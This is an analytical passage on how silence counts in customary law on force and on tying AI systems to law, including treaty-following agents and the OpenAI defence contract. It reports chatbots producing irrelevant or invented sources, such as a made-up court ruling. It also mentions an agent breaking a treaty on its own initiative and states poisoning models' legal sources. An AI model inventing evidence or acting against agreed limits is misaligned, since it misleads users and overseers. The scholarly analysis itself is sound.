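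Scholars have been readier than governments to treat silence as evidence. *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) lists eleven sets of operations for which legal writers have done so, including Israel's 1976 raid at Entebbe in Uganda, Colombia's 2008 attack on a rebel camp in Ecuador, and the campaign against the Islamic State group in Syria. More often than not, the writers were arguing for a wider right to use force, perhaps because someone who thinks the old rule still stands can cite the Charter and has less need of silence. As a result, a reader who learns the law mainly from commentary will mostly see silence used to argue that force is permitted.

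### Checking whether states were silent

Sometimes governments appear silent partly because of where people looked for their reactions. Writers have claimed that governments acquiesced in targeted killing (the planned killing of a particular person, often with an armed drone) as self-defence. Schweiger (2019), in *‘Targeted killing’ and the lack of acquiescence*, tested that claim by examining more than 900 debates in the UN Security Council and Human Rights Council for reactions to Israeli and American practice.

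Most states had condemned Israeli targeted killings. Many had also raised concerns about armed drones, but did not protest directly against the United States. Schweiger concludes that their silence about American strikes was not tacit consent, because it did not meet the legal conditions for acquiescence and could also be explained by the imbalance of power between the United States and most other governments.

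The study shows that much depends on how a researcher sorts governments' statements. If the researcher sorts them by the country that carried out the strike, a government that condemned Israel and said nothing about the United States appears once as an objector and once as silent. If the researcher sorts them by legal claim, the same government may count as an objector in both cases. The second method seems fairer when the claims are the same, because a state should not have to repeat its legal view every time someone acts contrary to that view. But the claims can differ. Israel acted partly in territory it occupied and relied on a particular legal framework there, so a government could consistently have condemned Israeli strikes and accepted American ones.

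Some of the concerns about drones are also hard to use as evidence that states reject the American self-defence claim. Schweiger cites an Austrian statement in the Security Council supporting a call for drone attacks to comply with humanitarian and human rights law. That statement is about how a state uses force and has little bearing on whether the state had a right of self-defence, so it probably shouldn't count as an objection to the self-defence claim. Schweiger has good evidence against a general consensus in favour of targeted killing, but not every expression of unease is an objection to the American legal position.

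### Which silences communicate anything

Azaria, who directs a research project on state silence at University College London, thinks the Court's phrase in *Pedra Branca* conflates two kinds of silence. Azaria's 2022 lecture *Not All State Silences 'Speak'* distinguishes silence that a state uses to send a message from silence that sends no message but from which a court presumes acceptance. In the second case, the state may be trying to hide its view, and the presumption gives the court an answer when it cannot know that view.

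States can agree beforehand on what silence will mean. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, for example, a state that does not object to another party's reservation within twelve months of being notified is generally considered to have accepted it. No comparable rule covers self-defence reports, so anyone who treats silence about them as acceptance is relying on a presumption.

Azaria's 2026 speech, which draws on a book and articles from the previous two years, sets out when that presumption might apply. Someone must have made a definite and consistent claim about the law that affects the silent state's rights. That state must know of the claim and be able to answer it, and a reasonable time must have passed. These factors interact, so a clear and widely repeated claim calls for an answer sooner than a vague one. Azaria argues that silence cannot mean acceptance when several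 governments join the same operation and give different legal reasons, because there is no single claim to accept.

It is harder to say which states have to respond. Azaria argues that UN members do not all have to protest against attempts to weaken the ban on force, even though each has a legal interest in it. States have a right to complain about breaches of the ban, but they may choose not to use it. If every state that stayed silent were taken to agree, a rule meant to protect everyone would become easier to erode than an ordinary one. Azaria expects a reaction from the victim, members of the Security Council, and other states that take part in the Council's debate. States in the region may also need to respond. Government legal advisers who answered Azaria's anonymous questionnaire disagreed about whether third states are expected to react, and some did not know whether their own government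 was expected to.

A separate problem is when states can be said to know about a legal claim. Azaria thinks that members of the Security Council know about a self-defence letter once it is available in the UN's online system, but that other states can be presumed to know only after the UN Secretariat publishes it in the *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council*, its official record of Council practice. Governments can learn of a major air strike from the news within an hour without learning the legal argument for it. In the invented case, every government would hear that the deploying state had bombed the nuclear site, but far fewer would know which legal argument its letter made.

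Because the ban on force is a peremptory norm, Azaria also wants weighty evidence before silence can change it. The example in the speech is a General Assembly debate, open to all members, in which a broad and representative group makes the same detailed legal claim. A stack of unanswered letters would be much weaker evidence. Azaria warns governments that silence has risks even when it is not acceptance, because a rule can eventually lapse if states stop objecting to widespread breaches, but sees no evidence that the ban on force is close to that point.

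Silence can even count as opposition. Azaria, in *Inferring a 'dispute' from state silence* (2025), argues that a court may infer that a state disagrees with another state's claim against it if the state knew of the claim, the circumstances called for a reaction, and it stayed silent for a reasonable time. Many courts need this inference because they can hear a case only if a dispute exists. The conditions are nearly the same as those for inferring acceptance, so an AI system cannot tell from the facts alone which inference to draw. It would also have to know which legal question the silence is being used to answer.

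### Asking a chatbot about custom

Much of the work in a review like Schweiger's is reading, which software can do faster than people. It could collect self-defence reports and debates in several languages and match each claim with the responses to it. This could help because lawyers have often inferred the practice of nearly 200 states from a handful of well-documented ones.

In *Large Language Models and International Law* (*Chicago Journal of International Law*, summer 2025), Deeks and Hollis reported an early, exploratory trial of general-purpose chatbots. They asked ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary rules and compared the answers with their own expert knowledge. Separately, they had ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot draft treaties. The trial did not use a scored set of questions, and the customary rules it covered did not include self-defence.

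The chatbots did well when asked whether familiar rules are custom. They identified the ban on torture as custom and correctly answered that custom does not prohibit the death penalty. They also rejected the claim that states have a right to a territorial sea of fifteen nautical miles. ChatGPT could describe the practice of particular countries, and for Nigeria it found a 2017 anti-torture statute that Meta AI missed. The questions on custom took less than forty minutes altogether and produced more than forty pages of answers.

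Results on persistent objectors were mixed. Asked whether any state was a persistent objector to the torture ban, ChatGPT answered that there were none. Meta AI first listed states accused of torture, rather than states that object to the ban, and reached the same answer as ChatGPT only after further prompting. Deeks and Hollis then pressed ChatGPT to treat countries that still execute people as persistent objectors to a ban on the death penalty. It correctly refused, explaining that widespread disagreement means there is no general rule to object to. The chatbots disagreed about whether the United States is a persistent objector to the view that a state that makes an invalid reservation to a treaty stays bound by the whole treaty. Meta AI said it was, while ChatGPT found state practice too divided to establish a rule. ChatGPT also confused two of the competing approaches to invalid reservations.

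The worst errors came when the researchers asked for evidence. ChatGPT had listed Australia among the states that objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles. Asked for proof, it produced sources showing that Australia supported a twelve-mile limit for itself. When questioned further, it acknowledged that it had no evidence of an objection to Peru. This is a serious mistake in measuring acceptance because it counts a state with no known reaction as an objector.

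Another error concerned the rule on when a state is responsible for what an armed group does, which is close to the law on force. ChatGPT named ten countries from Africa, Asia and Latin America as supporters of the rule. Its only source was a report on violence against lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa, which contained nothing about those governments' views on the rule. It then pointed to a meeting of the African Union's Peace and Security Council, but the record did not mention state responsibility either. Meta AI invented an International Court of Justice ruling on the death penalty and described the *Nicaragua* case as a 2001 decision of the United States Supreme Court.

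ChatGPT did not describe its own method reliably. It first answered that it looked for state practice and opinio juris, as a lawyer would. In a separate conversation, it answered that it predicted likely words from patterns in its training and was not evaluating evidence of practice in real time. Deeks and Hollis treat the second answer as accurate. That answer is closer to how such models work, though a model's description of itself is weak evidence. ChatGPT's conclusions were often right when its citations were wrong. This is more useful evidence, and it suggests that the model had learned what lawyers usually conclude without having a record of the evidence that it could produce.

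ChatGPT did better at drafting treaties. Deeks and Hollis asked for a treaty among the five permanent members of the Security Council to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. ChatGPT's draft defined the main terms, banned automated launch decisions and provided for inspections. When they asked how an American diplomat might persuade China to join, it gave eight credible arguments. They also requested an extradition treaty between the United States and China. ChatGPT's version let either side refuse a request on human rights grounds or because of the death penalty. American treaties do not usually include these grounds, but they made sense for this one. The drafts took about fifteen seconds. Drafting is an easier test in one respect, because a proposed clause does not have to be factually correct in the way that a statement that Australia objected in a particular year does.

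These were consumer chatbots of early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. A current system that can search UN records and check each citation against the document should avoid many of the same mistakes. Deeks and Hollis cite preliminary experiments from the time that used a better design, in which the legal scholar Tamar Megiddo gave language models existing datasets to analyse, including one on whether a military occupation can become unlawful. But better retrieval cannot settle what a missing reaction means.

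### When commentary outweighs governments

Deeks and Hollis worry more about the models' influence on the law than about individual mistakes. They suspect that a model's answers depend more on how much text supports a view than on who wrote it. Scholars and campaign groups, for example, publish far more about human rights law than most foreign ministries do, but their writings are not state practice. Deeks and Hollis say they lack the data to prove this suspicion.

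If they are right, the law on force would be an especially difficult subject for a model. Lewis and colleagues found that writers who rely on silence mostly do so to support wider claims to use force. A model trained on those writings might repeat their conclusion without the assumption about silence behind it. If the training text were mostly criticism of military action, the model could make the opposite error. In both cases, it would attribute a legal view to a government that had said nothing, based on what other people had written.

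Using only official documents would help only partly, because some governments publish detailed legal positions every year and others publish almost none. In 2018 the International Law Commission recommended that states publish more of their practice and that the UN put evidence of custom in an online database. Deeks and Hollis suggest that international institutions consider building their own model, which could give state documents more weight than commentary. These measures would give an AI system a better record, though countries with large legal departments would still supply most of it.

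People may also stop checking. Deeks and Hollis expect automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, to lead users to treat a model's account of the law as the law itself. They think users will look for errors less often as models become more reliable. A lawyer can open the cited document, but if an AI system uses its own summary of custom to decide whether to help plan a strike, there may be no lawyer to check the summary first.

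Once governments know that models influence legal opinion, they have a reason to fill the models' sources with the views they prefer. Records of state practice can also be falsified. A system that updates its reference law automatically therefore has to check each document's origin as well as its content.

### One claim, three counts

Suppose an AI system has an accurate record and has to decide whether states accept the claim that a state may use force in self-defence against an armed group in a country that has not consented. At the February 2021 meeting, 41 of the UN's 193 members spoke and 152 did not. Those totals are real, but the two splits among the speakers given here are invented. In the first, 12 states accept the claim, 20 reject it, and nine take no position. In the second, 20 accept it, 12 reject it, and nine take no position. In both cases, 161 states are silent on the claim,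 including the nine that spoke without taking a position.

| How the system scores silence | 12 accept, 20 reject | 20 accept, 12 reject |
|---|---|---|
| As acceptance | 173 of 193 (90%) | 181 of 193 (94%) |
| As neutral, leaving silent states out | 12 of 32 (38%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |
| As objection | 12 of 193 (6%) | 20 of 193 (10%) |

How silence is counted can decide the result, whatever the speakers say. If silence counts as acceptance, the claim would have had 79% support even if all 41 speakers had rejected it, because the other 152 states said nothing. When Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT how many states would have to abolish the death penalty before customary law prohibited it, the answer suggested that 75% to 80% would strengthen the case, provided that they were representative and acted from legal conviction. A system that used that figure and counted silence as acceptance could find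 a new rule in a debate where every speaker opposed it. If silence counts as objection, the claim fails even if every speaker supports it, because the speakers represent only 21% of states.

Neutral scoring is the only one of the three methods in which the governments that took a position decide the result, and it best fits the presumption that Lewis and colleagues propose. But the 63% support in the table counts only those governments. The International Law Commission requires broad and representative acceptance with little or no objection. Twenty supporters out of 193 states are not broad acceptance, and 12 open objections are hard to call few. The system should report that nobody has shown the rule to exist, despite the 63% support.

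A designer might try to follow Azaria by counting silence only where someone could have expected a reaction. This would most obviously include the nine speakers who took no position, since they knew of the debate and had the floor. If the system counts their silence as acceptance and ignores the 152 states that did not speak, support in the first version rises from 38% to 51%. With a simple majority as the threshold, two engineers could give their systems the same transcript and get opposite answers because they scored those nine states differently. However, an informal meeting is a weaker setting than the formal Council debates Azaria has in mind, and Azaria would want much more evidence before finding that a peremptory norm had changed.

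## How an AI system is tied to a body of law

Designers who tell an AI system to obey the law on force have to decide how much of that law the system should treat as fixed. They can fix the text, the rulings, the accepted reading of both, or the date after which new material stops counting, and can leave any of these open. The law the system follows may therefore be fixed in some respects and able to change in others, sometimes without anyone having planned it.

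### Text, rulings, readings and dates

The text of the law is the easiest part to keep constant. A system that stores Articles 2(4) and 51 of the UN Charter needs no update unless states amend those articles, which they have never done. But keeping the text constant achieves very little, because states have argued for eighty years about how the same words apply to imminent attacks, armed groups and host countries unwilling to act against them.

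A designer can freeze the set of rulings an AI system uses by listing them. If the list ends in 2005, it includes the Nicaragua and Armed Activities judgments, and no later judgment affects the system. The list doesn't settle what the rulings mean, however, and both sides of the debate about armed groups cite Armed Activities.

The accepted reading is the hardest part to hold constant, because no official document contains it. In the hypothetical case of the nuclear site, the text is "if an armed attack occurs", and the reading is what lawyers generally think "occurs" rules out. A designer can hold that reading constant only by adopting someone's statement of it, such as an expert manual, or by writing one. Otherwise the system applies whatever reading it learned in training, which may change when the developer replaces the model, even if the stored documents stay the same.

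"The law as of 1 January 2026" could mean the documents that existed that day or the law that was actually in force. The two can differ because customary law forms without an announcement. If a court held in 2030 that a customary rule had already existed in 2025, a lawyer applying the law of January 2026 would use the judgment, but a system that excluded every later document could not. The designer also has to choose whether to use the date of the system's release, the signing of a contract, the order to plan a strike, or the strike itself.

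### Static and dynamic reference

Lawyers dealt with a similar problem long before AI, because statutes and contracts often borrow rules from other documents instead of repeating them, a practice called incorporation by reference. A static reference borrows the rules as they stood on a particular day, so later changes to them don't affect the borrowing document. A dynamic reference borrows the rules as they stand when someone applies them.

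Investment agreements between companies and foreign governments sometimes contain a static reference. A company that needs decades to recover the cost of a mine does not want the host country to change the rules after the mine is built, so its lawyers may ask for a "freezing" or "stabilisation" clause. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) explains that under such a clause, only the laws in force at signing govern the agreement.

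Howard and Versweyveld take their example of a dynamic reference from *United States v. Winstar Corp.*, a 1996 US Supreme Court case. During a banking crisis, federal regulators had encouraged healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising the buyers favourable accounting treatment. The contracts also required the institutions to comply with "all applicable statutes" and regulations. Congress withdrew the accounting treatment in 1989, which left the merged institutions insolvent. According to Howard and Versweyveld, the Court held that the compliance clause required the institutions to obey new laws as they arose, not just the laws in force when the contracts were signed. The government could owe damages for breaking its promise, but the new law still applied.

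A phrase such as "applicable law" is therefore usually a dynamic reference, and anyone who wants a static one has to write it explicitly. By the same convention, an instruction to an AI system to "comply with applicable law" would be dynamic. But if the system cannot look up new law, it will apply the law it learned in training, so the reference would be static in practice.

### Where designers can make the tie

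Law can enter an AI system at several points. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on designing AI to operate in accordance with law. It lists many of these entry points and suggests comparing them by robustness, speed, cost and access. Speed here means how quickly a developer can add a constraint when the law becomes stricter, or remove one when it becomes more permissive.

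Training is the deepest of these points. A developer can add treaties, judgments and legal commentary to the text from which a model first learns, or can reward lawful answers in later rounds of training. Both change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, which then stay the same until someone retrains the model. Training therefore fixes the law durably but imprecisely, because nobody can tell from the weights which meaning of "armed attack" they contain. Retraining can also be expensive, and for the leading commercial models only a few employees of the developer can do it, though a government with its own copy of the weights could retrain the model itself.

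Developers also write specifications of how a model should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a document it calls a constitution. A specification is easier to inspect than a set of weights, and it changes only when its author rewrites it. The author can do that in an afternoon, but a change to a document used in training has its full effect only after more training. Whoever deploys the model can also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives at the start of each session, and a new system prompt takes effect at once.

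A third possibility is a document store that the system searches when a legal question arises. Kolt and colleagues suggest regularly updated collections of legal texts for particular jurisdictions. A designer who wants a fixed reference can make the collection read-only and date it. Otherwise, anyone who can add or delete documents can change the law the system applies without changing the model. A defence ministry that maintains the store has this power, and anyone who publishes online has a little of it if the system searches the open internet.

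A contract with the developer works differently because it binds people, and it affects a model's answers only if the developer builds safeguards to match its terms. In principle, its wording changes only when both parties agree, though one may have much more bargaining power.

| Where the tie is made | What keeps it fixed | What updates it | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights stay the same between training runs | New training | The developer, or anyone else with the weights and enough computing power |
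| Written specification | The author leaves the document alone | A new version, with retraining where needed | The developer; for a system prompt, often the deploying state |
| Document store | A dated, read-only collection | Adding or deleting documents | Whoever maintains the store |
| Contract | The agreed wording | An amendment, or a change in the law if the reference is dynamic | Both parties, and for a dynamic reference whoever makes the law |

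Most systems would combine several of these, and they can conflict. A model whose training ended in 2025 might retrieve from its store a 2027 judgment that contradicts what it learned in training. The designer has to decide in advance which source prevails.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, treats the law's ability to change as a reason to tie AI to it. Earlier legal scholars proposed translating a few rules into computer code before a system went into use. O'Keefe and his co-authors reject this because current models can read laws in ordinary language. They expect capable agents to find the relevant law, keep track of changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. They also prefer law to ethical principles chosen by a company, partly because law has recognised sources and an established procedure for settling disputes about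 its meaning.

Kolt and colleagues, who include O'Keefe, argue that the target an AI system is supposed to follow is updated "automatically" as legislatures amend and repeal laws and courts reinterpret them. The advantage is that the developer does not have to decide when society's rules have changed. But the system still has to receive the change, and Kolt and colleagues warn that developers will need to keep updating both the legal materials they use and the tests they run. An out-of-date test could do real harm, because it would mark a system wrong for applying the new law correctly, and the developer might then train the system to stop giving the right answer.

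Automatic updating suits statutes better than customary law. When a legislature amends a statute, it produces a new, dated text, and a system can replace the old version. A change in customary law produces no such document, so a system makes a legal judgment each time it updates its account of custom.

*Law-Following AI* warns that a system relying on its own legal reasoning to make such judgments might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. The article finds it more appealing for the system to predict what a court would decide, which ties it to a human authority. The prediction would have to leave out improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge or hiding evidence. The article also concedes that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. This problem is acute in the law on force, where a system asked about the nuclear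 site would often be predicting a judgment that no court will ever give.

The article also raises a concern about who controls the updates. If a single district judge could change how every law-following system in the United States interpreted a law, the pressure on that judge would be enormous, and a mistake by that judge would affect all of those systems at once. The article suggests sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. It leaves open whether the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch would conflict with a requirement that the branch's AI agents follow the law.

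### Treaty-following AI

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) adapt the idea to agreements between states. A treaty-following agent carries out its government's instructions but refuses any action that would violate a designated treaty, called an "AI-guiding treaty".

The main purpose of tying an AI system to a body of law is to make promises credible. Suppose two rival states agree that their AI agents will not attack each other's critical infrastructure. Neither can easily prove that it is keeping the promise, and inspections intrusive enough to do so might expose military secrets. An agent might also break the agreement on its own initiative to help its government, and the other side would probably assume that someone had ordered it. If both states could show that their agents refuse such attacks by design, they would need less inspection and have less to fear from overly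 loyal agents.

*Treaty-Following AI* describes one way to build such an agent with current methods. Before it accepts a goal or takes an action, the agent writes out a chain of reasoning, roughly as follows:

1. It looks for treaty problems in the goal or in its plan for reaching the goal.
2. It finds the provision that the plan might breach and considers the plausible interpretations of it.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other sources that the treaty allows, such as related rules of international law.
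4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares the result with an acceptable level of legal risk, which the treaty itself may set.
5. It refuses if the risk is too high, and otherwise continues.

Going through all this for every action would be slow and expensive. One proposal is for agents to share a database of reasoning from others that have already faced similar situations. The database would in effect be a body of precedent. An early interpretation, good or bad, could guide thousands of later decisions until someone removed it, and no one could tell this from reading the treaty.

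The states would also have to decide which agents the treaty covers. If it covered only the defence ministry's agents, a government could give the forbidden task to agents in another department. Publishing the agents' instructions would not be enough, because each side would still have to check that the other's agents were using them.

The proposal concentrates on treaties that states would write for advanced AI and leaves existing obligations, including the Charter and customary law, to later work. Maas and Olasunkanmi believe the approach could extend to these obligations, but reason that if it fails with a purpose-made treaty, it will probably fail with the rest of international law too. This order is sensible, but it means the proposal does not yet cover most of the law on force. It comes close when it mentions, among possible subjects for new agreements, limits on AI agents' ability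 to drive pre-emptive uses of force in ways that escalate a conflict.

A purpose-made treaty has practical advantages as a reference because the parties can agree on an authentic text, define its terms with machines in mind, and choose special rules of interpretation or a body to settle disputes. But unless they specify that the reference is static, their later practice could change the accepted interpretation without changing the text.

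### The OpenAI contract

In early 2026 OpenAI announced that its contract with the Pentagon fixed the applicable law in place. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) recounts the background. In January Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued a memo requiring the Pentagon's contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its agreement.

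The contract matters here because it is a real attempt to tie a military AI system to the law of a particular date. However, its published clauses do not mention the UN Charter or address the law on the resort to force, which governs whether the United States may lawfully attack another country. Tillipman notes that the military was reportedly using Claude in operations in Iran during the dispute, but Anthropic's two restrictions did not concern the legality of those operations either.

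OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the main clauses of its agreement with the Pentagon, now called the Department of War. The department may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", subject to the relevant law, its own operational needs and established safety protocols. The system may not control autonomous weapons by itself wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The same limit applies to other high-stakes decisions that need human approval. The clauses also cite Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, with its date of 25 January 2023, and require rigorous testing of AI in such weapons before deployment. For intelligence work, they list the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, an executive order and applicable departmental directives.

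OpenAI also said that the contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the department would have to keep to current standards even if the government changed the law or its own policies. When someone on social media asked which provision did this, Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, replied with the published clauses. When asked further about the phrase "applicable law", she wrote that the company had intended it to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

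Howard and Versweyveld argue that the words do not freeze the law. They say American courts would read "lawful purposes" as referring to the law at the time of use. The restriction on autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control, so it covers fewer cases whenever policy requires human control in fewer cases. They read the sentence about Directive 3000.09 as describing current policy, not as making the 2023 version a term of the contract. A drafter who wanted to freeze the law could have written a clause to do so, but the published text has none.

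*All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, adds that the specific rules on autonomous weapons are mostly the department's own policies, which it can change. The post also notes that Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate", which the US government has called a flexible term. Even if the contract froze the 2023 text, the department could change how it interprets that text.

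The critics are probably right about the wording. Only one of the published references has a date that could identify a particular version of the law. The years in the names of the two surveillance-related statutes are just part of their titles, and Congress has amended both statutes since. OpenAI's intention would matter more if the department had intended the same thing, but no published clause records a shared understanding of "applicable law".

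Howard and Versweyveld's argument from the limits of contract is less convincing. They cite a 1911 case in which the Supreme Court refused to enforce lifetime railway passes after Congress had banned free travel, and conclude that a contract cannot lock in old law against a new statute. But the railway had promised something that the law later prohibited, whereas the fear about the OpenAI contract is that the law might come to permit something the contract had ruled out. A company does not normally break the law by refusing to supply its product for a lawful use, and Congress could still pass any statute it liked. A clearly written static clause might therefore work. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government, which is generally not liable for the effect of its public and general acts on its own contracts, but a limit on how one department may use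 one product is very different from a promise not to legislate.

OpenAI's defence also relies on measures beyond the wording. The company says it keeps full control of its "safety stack", the technical safeguards it runs around the model, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses. It deploys the models only through the cloud, keeps security-cleared employees involved, and could end the contract if the department broke its terms. Tillipman considers the technical safeguards potentially the most meaningful protection, because they can stop a use as it happens, while a contract dispute may take months or years. But it is unclear whether the safeguards or the contract would prevail if OpenAI's software blocked something lawful. In his memo, Hegseth asks for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests that the contract would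 prevail.

Tillipman is more cautious about the date than the other critics and says that the public cannot assess how the freeze works without the full agreement. An unpublished clause might contain the missing words. Howard and Versweyveld accept this possibility but would find it surprising, because OpenAI had every reason to publish the language that best supported its case.

OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March after a public backlash. It prohibits intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and records that the department understands this to cover deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. The company added that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement. The amendment begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and again gives no date for those laws. The parties wrote down a shared understanding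 of surveillance and could have done the same for "applicable law".

A similar clause on the use of force would be harder to make effective. A contract requiring compliance with "the UN Charter as of 28 February 2026" would fix a text that was unlikely to change anyway, and the department's lawyers would still decide whether striking the nuclear site was self-defence.

### One written rule and five models

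AI models also differ in how they read a fixed text. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured these differences in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude as rules for a chatbot's responses. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

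For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a few rules, this happened in over 85% of conversations. One of these rules required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and another required it to clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

These figures probably overstate the problem for law. A case counted as disagreement if just one of the five models differed from the others. The rules are vaguer than most treaty provisions, and many of the conversations presumably had little to do with them. It is hard to know, for example, whether help with a spreadsheet complies with a rule about recognising equality. The models were also much weaker than the best ones now available. But the law on force also has vague terms, such as "necessary" and "imminent". Lawyers have disagreed about what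 they mean for decades, and better reasoning does not remove that ambiguity.

He and colleagues then tried to reduce the disagreement, which they measured by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges finds that a response complies, the entropy is

$$D = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The value is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a four-to-one split gives about 0.72 and a three-to-two split about 0.97.

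One remedy the researchers tested was to tell the models how to interpret the rules. They wrote twelve instructions modelled on the methods American courts use to interpret statutes, including a narrow reading close to the words and a broad reading guided by the purpose of the text. They tested these in 5,000 conversations on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Some instructions helped with one rule but not another, so no single method worked for every rule.

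Without instructions, all five models gave broad readings on average, although for some rules most models gave narrow ones. The effect of this tendency on the law on force is hard to predict, because a broad reading of Article 2(4) prohibits more force while a broad reading of Article 51 permits more. A designer who told a system only to "interpret broadly" would widen both the ban and its main exception, and the answer about the nuclear site might depend on which article the system considered first.

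The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. In this experiment, a single model judged each conversation under all twelve instructions, and a second model revised the rules' wording to bring the judgments closer together. When the second model changed a rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty to say that it must not "promote or condone" them, average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. For a rule about minimising threats to humanity, it fell from 0.413 to 0.033.

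Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. A lawyer might disagree about the rule on torture, since the original requires opposing torture and the revision only forbids supporting it. Rewriting a rule for consistency does not guarantee that it keeps to the rulemaker's intent, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

This may not matter much for a company's own constitution, because the company can decide that it prefers the new rule. A developer has no such authority over the Charter. If the developer's reference law specified that an armed attack "occurs" only once the attack has begun, every model might give the same answer about the nuclear site, but the developer would have produced that agreement by settling the dispute over anticipatory self-defence itself.

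## What a fixed restraint blocks

The argument against a fixed reference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some changes in the law on force are legitimate.
2. These changes often begin with conduct that the old rule forbids.
3. An AI system tied to the old rule refuses to take part in that conduct.
4. The restraint therefore blocks legitimate change.

The closest argument to this one in writing about AI concerns law enforcement. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns that AI agents able to detect and punish every breach could end civil disobedience and obstruct legal reform, because people who challenge a law might face sanctions before a court had heard them. Refusing to help is milder than punishing, since a government whose AI system will not plan a strike faces no penalty and can look for help elsewhere. The refusal blocks legal change only to the extent that the change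 required the strike and the government needed the system to carry it out.

### Testing the premises

Anyone who approves of the modern ban on conquest has already accepted the first premise, because that ban was once a change in the law. But people may call a change legitimate because states accepted it through a recognised process, or because the new rule is morally better than the old one. Tesón (2001) defends humanitarian intervention on moral grounds. He argues that a major purpose of governments is to protect human rights, so a government that seriously violates those rights undermines the one reason that justifies its power, and international law should not protect it. A reader can agree with this and still think that states have not changed the law. A designer who chose law as the standard, partly to avoid imposing a company's own morality, should care mainly about what states have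 accepted.

The second premise is true of only some changes. Johnston counts both new permissions and new prohibitions as changes in the law on force. A new permission that grows out of custom often starts with an unlawful act. A new prohibition does not need one, because a state can stop conquering its neighbours, or sign a treaty promising to stop, without breaking a law that allows conquest. The harm from a fixed reference in this case is that the AI system keeps applying the old law after the prohibition has formed.

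The third premise holds when the old rule is clear. If the rule was unclear on the date the designer chose, the system may still help. Governments have a reason to exploit any doubt because, as Johnston notes, presenting a new claim as existing law is tactically easier than asking for a change. A system tied to an old text could accept such a claim as a plausible reading of that text, which would let the new permission past the restraint without anyone updating the reference.

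### Five dates and four acts

The table tests the argument against history. Each cell gives the answer a system fixed on a given date would probably reach, then compares it with the law today. The table assumes that the state where the force is used has not consented and that no international body has authorised the action. The strike on the nuclear site would fall in the preventive column.

| Reference fixed in | Annexing conquered land | Striking an armed group abroad | Preventive strike | Intervening to stop mass killing |
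|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Mostly permits; unlawful today | Mostly permits; disputed today | Mostly permits; unlawful today on the majority view | Mostly permits; unlawful today on the majority view |
| 1945 | Refuses; still right | No clear answer; disputed today | Refuses; still right on the majority view | Refuses; still right on the majority view |
| 1986 | Refuses; still right | Refuses unless a state sent the group or was substantially involved; perhaps too strict today | Refuses; still right on the majority view | Refuses; still right on the majority view |
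| 2005 | Refuses; still right | No clear answer; disputed today | Refuses; still right on the majority view | Refuses; still right on the majority view |
| Today | Refuses | Disputed | Refuses on the majority view | Refuses on the majority view |

The 1920 row contains the worst mistakes. The main limit on war then was the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Members had to submit serious disputes to arbitration or to the League's Council, and wait three months after the award or report before going to war. As Pobjie explains, the Covenant did not prohibit war if the attempt at settlement failed and the waiting period had passed. It did oblige members to respect one another's territory against "external aggression", so a cautious system might have refused to help attack a fellow member. But that obligation did not protect Germany, Soviet Russia or the United States, which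 were all outside the League in 1920.

A conqueror could also make the loser sign the land away. Pobjie quotes the United States government's account of the traditional doctrine, under which threats or force did not affect a treaty's validity. On that account, the doctrine came under attack with the Covenant, but only the Charter overturned it.

The turning point was the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, whose parties condemned recourse to war for settling international disputes and renounced it "as an instrument of national policy". The pact bound all but four of the states that existed before the Second World War. It had no sanctions, and it referred to war, not force. The legal historian Randall Lesaffer thinks this left states room to use force under other names, mainly self-defence, while the international lawyer Ian Brownlie thought that states understood the pact to ban any substantial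 use of armed force. Japan exploited the uncertainty in 1931, when it seized Manchuria without declaring war and claimed to be defending itself. The UN Charter closed most of the gap in 1945 by prohibiting the threat or use of force.

A system fixed to the law of 1920 and still in use in 1950 would therefore have helped its government conquer a neighbour if the government had first followed the right procedure. A fixed reference excludes new prohibitions as well as new permissions, and in this table the missing prohibition does far more harm.

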